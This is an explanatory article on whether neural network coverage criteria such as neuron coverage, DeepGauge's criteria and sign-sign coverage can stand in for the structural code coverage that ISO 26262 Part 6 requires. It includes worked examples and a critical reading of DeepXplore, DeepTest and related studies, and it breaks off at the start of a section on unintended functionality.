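# Neural network coverage criteria as counterparts of ISO 26262 structural code coverage

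## What ISO 26262 asks of structural coverage, and what it measures on a neural network

Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal elements, such as statements or branches, that a set of tests has exercised. Developers of safety-critical software measure it to find code that no test has run, and in the car industry they do so because of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Many cars now also rely on neural networks, which learn from examples to recognise pedestrians, lanes and other vehicles. The standard's code metrics are poorly suited to such software. Since 2017 researchers have proposed measures of activity inside the network, starting with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Whether any of these measures can replace code coverage depends on the purpose of code coverage in ISO 26262.

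### The coverage requirement in Part 6

In ISO 26262, functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Part 6 of the standard covers software. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of that part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, in 2011, and it applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition replaced it in 2018 and added trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO confirmed the second edition in 2024, so it is still current.

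A network that overlooks a pedestrian in fog may not have malfunctioned in this sense. A companion standard, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that come from the limits of a working sensor or algorithm. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) noted that the SOTIF draft of the time addressed these limits in hazard analysis and vehicle testing but set no requirements for developing the software itself. Developers still had to use Part 6 of ISO 26262 for those requirements.

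How strictly Part 6 applies depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Developers list the hazards, such as a car following the one ahead too closely, and rate the risk of each from A (lowest) to D (highest). They then set a safety goal for each hazard. The goal and every safety requirement derived from it, including those for software, inherit the hazard's ASIL. For each ASIL, the tables in Part 6 mark each development method as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither recommended nor discouraged (o).

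The coverage requirement, numbered 9.4.5 in the 2011 edition and reproduced in full by Salay and Czarnecki, applies to unit testing, in which developers test the smallest separate pieces of the software. Coverage has two purposes: to evaluate the completeness of the test cases, and "to demonstrate that there is no unintended functionality", meaning behaviour not specified in any requirement. Developers have to determine how far their tests cover the unit's requirements. They also have to measure structural coverage, using a table of three metrics: statement coverage, branch coverage, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The requirement doesn't specify a percentage, but where developers consider the structural coverage insufficient, they must either specify more test cases or provide a rationale.

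*Assisted Coverage Closure* (Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues, 2015) explains how the written requirements let engineers use structural coverage to assess both the completeness of the tests and the absence of unintended functionality in the software. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, so if every requirement seems to have its tests and some code has still not run, the software contains behaviour that the tests do not account for, and perhaps the requirements do not either. Without requirements, coverage shows only that some code ran.

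The current edition appears to require slightly less of structural coverage. According to an unofficial Chinese translation, *ISO 26262-6:2018* (2025), the requirement is now numbered 9.4.4, and developers use coverage to evaluate the completeness of the verification and to show that unit testing has met its objectives. The requirement mentions unintended functionality only as an example of what coverage can reveal. Developers must still verify its absence, but under a separate requirement, 9.4.2, for which they combine several methods. If the translation is faithful, coverage no longer has to demonstrate that absence. This matters for neural networks because a substitute metric that could never do so might still help uncover some unintended behaviour.

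### Three metrics on one decision

Statement coverage is the fraction of statements that the tests execute at least once. Branch coverage is the same fraction for branches, the alternative routes out of a decision such as an "if". *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) explains that when an "if" has no "else", a test that enters its body covers every statement in it but doesn't test what happens when the condition is false. Branch coverage requires that test too. Full branch coverage therefore implies full statement coverage, but not the reverse.

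MC/DC looks inside the decision. Suppose that software releases a car's parking brake when A and (B or C) is true, where A means that the driver's foot is on the pedal, B that the driver has pressed the release switch, and C that a workshop diagnostic mode is on. MC/DC requires tests showing that each of these conditions can change the outcome independently. Four tests are enough, each written here as the truth values of A, B and C in order:

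| Test | Brake released? | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | yes | starting point |
| FTF | no | compared with TTF, A alone changes the outcome |
| TFF | no | compared with TTF, B alone changes the outcome |
| TFT | yes | compared with TFF, C alone changes the outcome |

TTF and FTF already give full branch coverage, since the decision is true in one and false in the other, and diagnostic mode is off in both. Suppose that no requirement mentions a diagnostic mode, and that a developer left the condition in from the prototype. A team that stops at branch coverage can reach 100% without noticing, but a team that needs MC/DC has to run TFT, and to judge the result it has to look up what the brake should do in diagnostic mode. Coverage can expose unintended functionality in this way, when somebody consults the requirements and finds nothing that describes the behavior being tested.

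Nellis and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing a test vector, which is only a set of input values, from a test case, which also includes the expected result. Tools can generate vectors until every branch has run, but only the requirements supply the expected result. DO-178C, the corresponding standard in aviation, forbids developers from reaching full coverage by generating vectors blindly.

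For the levels at which each metric applies, Nellis and colleagues summarise the 2011 edition:

| Metric (unit level, 2011 edition) | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

These levels are recommendations, and the metrics are alternatives to one another. Under the rules of the 2011 edition, ISO expects developers to choose an appropriate combination, prefer the more highly recommended methods, and justify the choice. Papers that mention the levels in passing tend to present them as requirements. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) presents statement coverage at ASIL A and MC/DC at ASIL D as mandatory, and *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) describes complete MC/DC as something ISO 26262 enforces,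 without mentioning levels. 江苏省汽车工程学会's *汽车电子功能安全软件测试及评价方法* (2025), a testing standard from the automotive engineering society of China's Jiangsu province, does set mandatory thresholds, but they are its own: 100% statement coverage at ASIL A, 100% branch coverage at B and C, and 100% MC/DC at D.

Nellis and colleagues list several reasons why tests may leave a line of code unexecuted. The team may have overlooked a case in the requirements, and then it writes the missing test. The requirement may be too vague and need sharpening. The line may implement a feature that nobody asked for, which has to be removed. Or the line may be dead code, which no input can reach. Dead code may be a programming error, a leftover from a code generator, or a deliberate safeguard against faults that engineers can exercise only by injecting a fault. Telling these cases apart is slow and expensive, but the team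 can act on each of them.

The metric is useful mostly for finding these gaps. Once they are closed, it provides little further information. According to the 2021 guidelines, "very high code coverage guarantees little". Even full MC/DC does not rule out faults, since a covered line can still compute the wrong result.

### The same metrics on a neural network

A neural network consists of many small arithmetic units, the neurons, which stand in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation, and it goes on to the next layer. One very common activation function is ReLU, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

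z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and activation = max(0, z)

With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a bias of 1, z is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and the neuron outputs 0. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) concluded that the difficulty of satisfying MC/DC on a neural network depends on the activation function. With the arctangent, a smooth curve, a neuron contains no "if", so a single test satisfies MC/DC for the whole network. With ReLU, every neuron contains an "if" that checks whether z is positive. The number of branching possibilities then grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Cheng and colleagues call MC/DC intractable. They propose dropping such criteria for neural networks and proving safety properties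 mathematically.

The claim about arctangent is right, at least for the neurons themselves, but the claim about ReLU does not follow. The objection below is original analysis, not a published finding. It applies the definition of MC/DC to the code of one neuron.

MC/DC applies to each decision separately. The Jiangsu standard, which takes its definition from China's national version of ISO 26262, counts the outcomes of individual conditions that tests have shown to affect a decision independently. A ReLU decision has only one condition, z > 0, so no other condition can mask its effect. MC/DC on a ReLU therefore reduces to branch coverage, which requires z to be positive in one test and non-positive in another. A network of 100 neurons has 200 such outcomes to cover. Any image covers 100 of them, because every neuron is either on or off. Each of the remaining 100 needs at most one more image,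 so 101 images are enough if every neuron can take both states. Some neurons may not be able to, but one that no input can switch on is similar to dead code, which engineers have procedures for handling.

The exponential figure is the number of conceivable on/off combinations across all the neurons, which for 100 neurons is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A criterion that required every combination could not be met in practice. It would be closer to path coverage, which requires testing every route through a program from start to finish. A program with 100 independent "if" statements in a row also has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but its branches can still be tested.

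Joint patterns do cause difficulty for proof, the alternative that Cheng and colleagues prefer, because a proof about a ReLU network has to hold for all reachable patterns. They tested a network that suggests how a car should move on a motorway, and tried to prove that it never suggests a large sideways velocity towards a neighbouring vehicle. For the largest version, with 4 × 60 neurons, the search for the highest possible sideways velocity ran out of time, but they proved in about three hours that it never exceeds 3 metres per second. This result is stronger than any a test suite could give, but it covers only one property of a small network.

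MC/DC on a ReLU network is therefore tractable, but it may also be worthless. The 200 obligations arise only if the code contains a separate "if" for each neuron, and programmers rarely write it that way. In ordinary inference code, the code that runs a trained network, a loop can apply one shared line to every neuron, with the weights read from a file. The source then contains a single ReLU decision with two outcomes. One image will normally produce both positive and negative sums, which is enough to bring statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC of that line to 100%. If the programmer instead calls a built-in maximum function, the line has no decision to cover, and MC/DC is as trivial for the ReLU network as for the arctangent one.

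The coverage figure would also be the same if somebody replaced the trained weights with random numbers. The weights hold what the network has learned, including anything it should not have learned, and code coverage does not measure them. One picture of an empty road could count as a complete test suite for a pedestrian detector. Code coverage therefore fails to serve either of the purposes in the 2011 edition.

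Counting neurons instead of lines fixes the calculation, but gaps in coverage become harder to interpret. If a neuron has never been active, a test may be missing, a requirement may be missing, or the neuron may be dead. No requirement mentions individual neurons, and often there is no full specification of the task either, since nobody can write down exactly what makes something a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki estimated that without a specification, only about half of the testing methods in Part 6, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, still apply. A neuron's role may also change, since retraining on slightly different data can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) noted in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*.

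Salay and Czarnecki nevertheless thought that similar metrics designed for neural networks could fulfil the intent of the coverage requirement. They named neuron coverage and an adaptation of MC/DC as candidates.

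## Neuron coverage in DeepXplore and DeepTest

Neuron coverage is the simpler of the two candidates that Salay and Czarnecki named. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed it as the neural equivalent of code coverage and built a testing tool of the same name around it. For a threshold t, which the engineer picks, a test set T and a network with the set of neurons N, the formula is:

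NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, and the vertical bars count the members of a set.

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" where this one has "for at least one". Read literally, it would count a neuron only if every test activated it, so adding a test could never raise coverage. This must be a mistake, because Pei and colleagues state in their experiments that one input is enough. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) writes the formula with "there exists". *RobOT* (2021) and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) define the measure the same way in words.

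A network of three neurons shows how little the measure demands. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its neurons have these values before ReLU:

u₁ = x₁, u₂ = x₂, v = ReLU(u₁) + ReLU(u₂) − 1

With a threshold of 0, the single input (2, 2) gives u₁ = 2, u₂ = 2 and v = 3. All three neurons are active, so coverage is 100% after one test. This test doesn't show what the network does when u₁ is negative, or when both inputs are so small that v stays off, as at (0.3, 0.3). Adding the test (−1, −1), which activates no neurons, leaves coverage at 100%, whereas the formula as printed would give 0%. Unlike branch coverage, neuron coverage never requires a test in which a neuron is off.

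### DeepXplore: disagreement between networks

An automatic testing tool also needs a test oracle, a rule that decides whether an output is right or wrong. Because labeling inputs by hand is expensive, Pei and colleagues used differential testing, a technique from ordinary software testing. They ran several networks built for the same task on the same input and compared the outputs. If two networks steer left and one steers right, at least one is probably wrong, so the test doesn't need a manual label.

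DeepXplore starts from a seed, an input that all the networks put in the same class c, for example "car". It picks one network j at random and a neuron n that no test has activated so far. Then it changes the input so as to increase this quantity:

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The quantity grows when the other networks keep assigning a high probability to "car", when network j assigns it a lower probability, and when the output of neuron n moves towards its threshold. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of these three effects.

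DeepXplore uses gradient ascent to increase its objective. Unlike training, it keeps the networks' weights fixed and changes the input image. It calculates how the objective would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves the image a step in the direction that increases the objective, and repeats until the networks disagree. It then saves the image as a test, records which neurons the image activated, and continues with the next seed until coverage reaches a target.

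Unconstrained gradient ascent can produce images that no camera would take, so DeepXplore restricts each step. The lighting constraint only allows it to brighten or darken the whole image by the same amount. Other constraints allow it to change one small rectangle to simulate a blocked lens, or to add tiny black patches to simulate dirt.

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), general photographs (ImageNet), PDF files, Android apps, and road images from Udacity's self-driving challenge. The driving networks were versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 with 844 to 1,560 neurons. From 2,000 seed inputs per network, DeepXplore found 1,720 to 1,930 disagreements for the driving networks, 789 to 1,253 for the PDF classifiers and 2,000 for each Android classifier. One driving network correctly steered left on a bend, but steered right, towards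 the guardrail, when the same image was slightly darker. With equal numbers of inputs, DeepXplore's tests covered on average 34.4% more neurons than randomly chosen inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong.

All the "errors" in these counts are disagreements between networks. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the tool misses errors when every network makes the same mistake. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, observed such misses when they used the method, and also found that it flagged several inputs that were correct.

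Because the search pursues disagreement and coverage together, the totals don't show how much coverage contributed. One experiment separates the two. Pei and colleagues ran the tool three times on 2,000 digit images with the coverage term switched off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1):

| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on | Average pixel change from the seed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
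| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

With the coverage term, the tool gained little more than one percentage point of coverage and found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements. Nearly all the coverage in this experiment was therefore reached without optimizing for it. Pei and colleagues defend the term by arguing that it makes the tests more diverse and that many disagreements may share one root cause. Diversity is a reasonable goal, but they measure it as the total pixel change between a test and its seed. The tool could only brighten or darken images in this experiment, so a higher figure mostly means a bigger change in brightness and does not indicate how many root causes the disagreements have.

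DeepXplore reports evidence that neuron activity reflects something about the input. In a digit network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, while two images of different digits had 46. A test set with more kinds of digit will therefore tend to cover more neurons, though counting the labels would also show how many kinds it contains.

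### DeepTest: rain, fog and a steady steering wheel

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied neuron coverage to driving and removed the need for several networks. They tested three entries from the Udacity challenge that predict a steering angle from camera images: Rambo (second place), Chauffeur (third) and Epoch (sixth).

Their oracle rests on the idea that some changes to a picture should not change the driving. If it starts to rain, the road still bends the same way. Such a rule, which relates the outputs for two versions of an input, is a metamorphic relation. Requiring identical angles would raise many false alarms, since a car can safely steer a little differently, so Tian and colleagues allowed a margin:

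(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

θ̂ is the angle that the human driver chose for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. They set λ to 5 for their main results. The margin is wide. The networks work on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, and the reported error for Chauffeur is 0.06, so by these figures a deviation of up to about 14 degrees passes. The rule also compares the altered image with the human's angle, not with the network's own angle for the original. An image on which the network already steered badly can therefore count as an error even if the rain made no difference.

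Tian and colleagues altered the images in nine ways: brightness, contrast, blur, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, and rain and fog effects from Photoshop filters. For all but rain and fog, they also ran a greedy search guided by neuron coverage. The search applies two randomly chosen changes to a seed image. If the result activates neurons that no earlier image activated, the search keeps it and uses it as a new starting point, trying the same changes first. After a set number of failures, the search moves on to another image.

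DeepTest's guided search raised neuron coverage. In Chauffeur's image-processing part, 100 seed images covered 46% of the neurons. Applying single changes to those seeds produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75%, while the guided search reached 88% with 254 images. For Epoch, the corresponding coverage figures were 25%, 41% and 51%. However, the guided search combined several changes in each image, so some of its gain over single changes may come from combining them rather than from the guidance.

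For errors, the picture is different. With λ at 5, the counts by source were:

| Source of the images | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Coverage-guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 |

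(Tian and colleagues swap the rain and fog totals in their running text, but their breakdown by model settles which is which.)

Coverage guided the choice of images for only 820 of the 6,339 errors, or 13%. Almost two thirds of the total came from one combination, the Rambo model in fog. A tester could have found those by adding fog to the test images, without measuring neuron coverage. Coverage may have helped find the 820, but measuring how much would require combining the same image changes at random, without checking coverage, and counting the errors. Tian and colleagues report no such comparison.

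The totals also depend heavily on the margin. Single changes produced 23,391 errors with λ at 1 and 3 with λ at 10. The 330 errors in the table were counted after a filter had removed changes, such as large rotations, that raised the network's average error too far above its error on the originals. The filter makes sense because a road rotated by 30 degrees may require a different steering angle, but it wasn't applied to rain, fog or the guided search. The researchers inspected the reported errors by eye and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false positives. The share was higher among the guided images, at 5.6%.

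Tian and colleagues also argued that neuron coverage is a good guide because it correlates with the steering angle. The correlation was strong for Epoch, at 0.78. For Chauffeur and Rambo it was statistically significant but negative and very weak, at −0.10 and −0.11. Retraining did clearly help. After Epoch had trained on some of the altered images, which were ordinary rain and fog images chosen at random, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain.

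### How soon the measure runs out

A test suite can reach full neuron coverage very early. Sekhon and Fleming cite experiments by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%. When they ran the DeepXplore code on LeNet-1, a digit network with 52 neurons, two inputs were enough, and the tool could still find many more errors. Once coverage is full, the metric can no longer guide testing, because every later test scores the same.

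In Pei and colleagues' earlier experiment, by contrast, ten random inputs ran 100% of the code but never covered more than 34% of a network's neurons. Much of the difference from Sun and colleagues' results comes from the threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. Pei and colleagues set it at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Sun and colleagues count any neuron with a positive value. Usman and colleagues later tested an image classifier, ResNet20, on the same 10,000 images at several thresholds. Coverage was 100% at 0 and 0.2, 99% at 0.5, and 14% at 0.75. An engineer who has to report a coverage figure can therefore get almost any number by choosing the threshold, and has no requirement to base that choice on.

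*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) identifies two more faults in how DeepXplore applies its threshold. DeepXplore uses the same threshold for every neuron, although some neurons' outputs vary much more than others'. It also rescales each layer separately for each image, so that the lowest output becomes 0 and the highest 1. Outputs of 1, 2 and 5 become 0, 0.25 and 1, and so do outputs of 10, 20 and 50. A neuron with a low output can therefore pass the threshold if the other outputs in its layer are even lower. Ma and colleagues also found that neuron coverage was almost the same for ordinary test images and adversarial ones at all four thresholds they tried.

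### DeepGauge's finer criteria

Their remedy was to judge each neuron against its own history. They ran the training data through the network and recorded the lowest and highest output of every neuron, low and high. Most of their new criteria ask where the test outputs fall relative to that range:

| Criterion | What counts as covered | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | each of k equal sections of the range from low to high that some test reaches | k × number of neurons |
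| Neuron boundary coverage | each neuron that some test pushes above high, plus each that some test pushes below low | 2 × number of neurons |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | each neuron that some test pushes above high | number of neurons |
| Top-k neuron coverage | each neuron that is among the k most active in its layer on some test | number of neurons |

Suppose the training inputs of the three-neuron network ranged from −5 to 5 in both x₁ and x₂. Then u₁ and u₂ ranged from −5 to 5, and v from −1 to 9. With k = 4, the input (2, 2) falls in one of the four sections of each neuron's range, so k-multisection coverage is 25%, whereas neuron coverage was 100%. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage are both 0. The input (6, 2) pushes u₁ above its old maximum, which raises boundary coverage to 1/6 and strong activation coverage to 1/3. Boundary coverage can never reach 100%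 here, because no input makes v smaller than −1. Real networks have the same limit, because if a neuron's output after ReLU was 0 at some point in training, no test can push it lower. Ma and colleagues noticed that the lower boundaries were harder to cover and suspected that ReLU was the cause.

k-multisection coverage can't saturate as neuron coverage does, for a simple arithmetical reason. Each test puts a neuron in one section, so 25 tests can reach at most 25 sections, which is 2.5% if k is 1,000. Ma and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs with k = 10,000. The highest possible score was 50%, and they measured 22.8% on ResNet-50, a network with about 94,000 neurons. But the difficulty again depends on a number the engineer chooses. With k = 10, Usman and colleagues got 95% on LeNet-1 and almost 99% on ResNet20 from the standard test images alone.

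To show that the new criteria detect what neuron coverage misses, Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to the ordinary test images and measured coverage again. Coverage rose in most cases, but this alone is weak evidence because the additions doubled the number of tests, and adding tests can't lower coverage. Their results for VGG-19, another image network, can be examined more closely because they cover two quite different attacks. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount, while the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image.

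| VGG-19 | Ordinary images | With fast gradient sign examples | With Carlini–Wagner examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage (k = 10,000) | 13.5% | 18.8% | 18.5% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2.8% | 8.7% | 2.9% |

k-multisection coverage rose by nearly the same amount with both attacks, and might have done so with another 5,000 ordinary photographs. Boundary coverage tripled with one attack and stayed put with the other, so the extra tests can't explain that rise. It seems to respond to inputs unlike the training data, and the Carlini–Wagner examples show that a network can go wrong without any such sign. Ma and colleagues themselves caution that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects, and *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that ranking tests by coverage criteria is not effective.

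Boundary coverage figures also vary widely between laboratories. On LeNet-1 with the standard digit images, Ma and colleagues measured 43.3%, while Usman and colleagues measured 0.87%. The two groups used different trained copies of the network, and perhaps different code, but such a large gap makes it hard to see what minimum a standard could set.

Researchers have kept adding criteria. *Themis* (2024) lists measures based on combinations of neurons within a layer, paths through the network, and how surprising an input is. Neuron coverage and the four criteria from *DeepGauge* do not measure the connections between layers. For example, on the three-neuron network, a test suite could satisfy top-1 coverage and reach every section of u₁, u₂ and v without a pair of tests in which u₁ alone switches v on.

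## Criteria modelled on MC/DC, and whether they meet the ISO requirement

Sun and colleagues designed their 2018 criteria to measure those connections, as a neural network counterpart of MC/DC. MC/DC requires tests in which each condition independently changes the outcome of a decision. Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions, because a neuron adds up the weighted outputs of that layer much as a decision combines its conditions. In 2019 Sun, Huang and colleagues published a revised version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, with a further experiment on what the criteria measure.

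### Sign-sign coverage

The main criterion is sign-sign coverage. A neuron's sign is positive if its sum before ReLU is zero or more, and negative otherwise, so the sign shows whether the neuron is on. Take a neuron i in one layer and a neuron j in the next. Two tests cover the pair (i, j) if they meet three conditions:

- the sign of i differs between the two tests;
- every other neuron in i's layer has the same sign in both;
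- the sign of j differs between the two tests.

With O as the set of all such pairs in the network, the coverage of a test set T is:

SS(T) = |{(i, j) ∈ O : some two tests in T cover (i, j)}| / |O|

The three-neuron network from the previous section has two pairs, (u₁, v) and (u₂, v). Three tests cover both:

| Test | u₁ | u₂ | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
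| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first and third tests differ in the signs of u₁ and v, and the second and third differ in the signs of u₂ and v. These tests also switch every neuron both on and off, which neuron coverage does not require. Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, since a neuron that changes sign must be on in one of the two tests.

The resemblance to MC/DC is looser than it appears, because a neuron can stay positive while its output changes a great deal, whereas a program condition that stays true has not changed at all. In the table above, the neuron that keeps its sign also keeps its value, but the definition doesn't require this. For example, between the tests (−1, 3) and (0.2, 0.3), u₁ switches on, u₂ stays positive, and v falls from 2 to −0.5. The tests therefore cover (u₁, v), even though switching u₁ on pushed v up and v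 switched off because u₂ fell from 3 to 0.3.

The same thing happens in the example Sun and colleagues use to explain the definition. Their condition neuron drops from 0.4 to 0, and the sum in the decision neuron drops from 0.8 to −14. The weight between the two neurons is 2, so the condition neuron accounts for only 0.8 of that drop. The remaining 14 comes from another neuron in its layer, which rises from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. That neuron counts as unchanged because 0 and 2 are both classed as "positive". If it had stayed at 0, the decision neuron's sum would have been 0 and its sign would not have changed. Sun and colleagues describe sign-sign coverage as evidence that one neuron independently affects another, but that claim is too strong for their own example.

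### The three variants

A change in a neuron's value can affect the network's output even when the neuron's sign stays the same, so Sun and colleagues added three criteria based on values as well as signs. An engineer has to decide how large a change in value counts, for example a doubling. In every row below, the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer keep their signs. The last column shows two tests that cover (u₁, v) on the small network.

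| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | changes sign | (2, −1) and (−1, −1): v goes from 1 to −1 |
| Sign-value | changes sign | keeps its sign, but its value changes enough | (−1, 3) and (4, 3): v goes from 2 to 6 |
| Value-sign | keeps its sign, but its value changes enough | changes sign | (0.3, 0.3) and (2, 0.3): v goes from −0.4 to 1.3 |
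| Value-value | keeps its sign, but its value changes enough | keeps its sign, but its value changes enough | (2, 0.3) and (8, 0.3): v goes from 1.3 to 7.3 |

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They acknowledge that they chose these thresholds empirically. To save time, they set no minimum change for the condition neuron. This makes value-sign and value-value coverage much easier to reach, because two tests that change the decision neuron as required then satisfy the criterion for practically every neuron in the layer before it.

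All four definitions also apply to groups of neurons, which Sun and colleagues call features. A group changes sign only if every neuron in it does.

### What the tests cost and how much they covered

The number of pairs is the product of the sizes of each two adjacent layers, summed over the network. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each have 2,000 neurons to cover but a million pairs. One of the digit classifiers in the experiments has 378 hidden neurons in five layers and 22,852 pairs between those layers.

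Ordinary images seldom differ in the way the criterion requires, so Sun and colleagues generate the tests. Their first method uses linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. This is possible because the network's calculation is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off ReLU neurons. The tool takes the pattern of an existing image and reverses the signs that the criterion requires to be reversed. It then uses a solver to find a new image that fits the changed pattern while keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible.

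Each call took between half a second and a second on a laptop. One call per pair would take between four and five hours for the classifier with 378 hidden neurons. A million calls at half a second each would take almost six days, and calls get slower as networks grow. Sun and colleagues also tried a shortcut that keeps only the ten strongest incoming connections of each neuron, which would reduce the million pairs to 10,000. The shortcut changed coverage on the digit classifiers by no more than about four percentage points.

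Linear programming can't handle very large networks or activation functions that are curved throughout, such as the sigmoid. Those cases use a gradient search instead, which moves a copy of the image away from the original until the right neurons change sign, and back towards it when too many others do. This search is faster than linear programming but may miss a solution that exists.

On ten digit classifiers, all at least 97% accurate, the linear programming method reached the following coverage:

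| Criterion | Lowest of the ten networks | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7% | 100% |
| Sign-value | 98.3% | 100% |
| Value-sign | 99.1% | 100% |
| Value-value | 93.9% | 100% |

The three lowest sign-sign results, between 86 and 90%, all came from networks with five hidden layers, and pairs deeper in a network tended to be harder to cover. If the solver finds no image for a pair, this rules out only images that share the starting image's on/off pattern, and another starting image might work. The team therefore can't easily tell whether an uncovered pair needs another test or can't be covered by any input.

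On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gradient search brought sign-sign coverage above 90%. On VGG16, a large image classifier, Sun and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs instead of attempting full coverage, and used arbitrary groups of neurons as conditions.

High coverage doesn't mean that a network is good. Sun and colleagues compared a digit classifier with 14,208 hidden neurons to a cruder one with 1,536. For one pair of feature maps (groups of neurons that share their weights), sign-sign coverage was 99.7% for the larger network and 100% for the cruder one. The cruder network did far worse on the generated tests, with 7.6% adversarial examples against 1.6%. This isn't a defect in the measure, since code coverage also describes the tests rather than the program, but a safety case would need the test results as well.

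### Completeness of the tests

Salay and Czarnecki kept both purposes of the 2011 coverage requirement, completeness of the tests and absence of unintended functionality, when they rewrote it for machine learning. Their version, 9.4.5ML, repeats the original text and adds a sentence requiring any extra test cases to comply with the data set requirements. The amended text still refers to the table of code metrics. Neuron coverage and the adapted MC/DC appear only in the commentary, without an experiment showing that they serve the same purposes.

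The added sentence is sensible because, without a link between data requirements and structural coverage, a team could raise its coverage with images that no car will ever see. Under their scheme, developers first specify what the data must contain and check that it covers the range of situations the car will meet. They then use structural coverage to check the implementation. When Sun and colleagues generated tests that pushed neurons in VGG16 past the highest values seen in training, for example, they had to alter the images far more than for sign-sign coverage.

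However, full coverage may be impossible to achieve. *The Good and the Bad* (2022), a study of neuron coverage as a validation technique, found that coverage has an upper bound when test data come from a restricted domain. Requirement 9.4.5ML lets a team give a rationale for insufficient coverage instead of adding tests. But the team would have to explain why the uncovered neurons or pairs don't matter, without any specification of what they do.

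The best evidence that sign-sign coverage is related to completeness is an experiment that Sun and colleagues added in 2019. They treated the ten digits as ten functions of the network, and the 10,000 validation images as fairly representing what its developers wanted. They measured coverage with only the images of 0, then with those of 0 and 1, and so on up to all ten digits. Neuron coverage and a two-section version of DeepGauge's k-multisection coverage both passed 90% with the zeros alone, while sign-sign coverage rose roughly linearly as they added digits.

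This is a real advantage over neuron coverage, but the experiment did not separate the variety of the images from their quantity. Each added digit also added about 1,000 images, and more images can only raise coverage. Comparing, say, 1,000 zeros with 100 images of each digit would have separated the two effects. The coverage percentages are also hard to interpret. With all 10,000 images, which by assumption represent everything the network should do, sign-sign coverage reached only about 30% at most, and the slope differed between networks. A team that measured 25% could not tell whether its tests were nearly complete or badly lacking.

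### Unintended functionality

The second purpose is harder to meet. In the parking-brake example, MC/DC could expose the leftover diagnostic mode because the uncovered condition stood for something an engineer could look up in the requirements.

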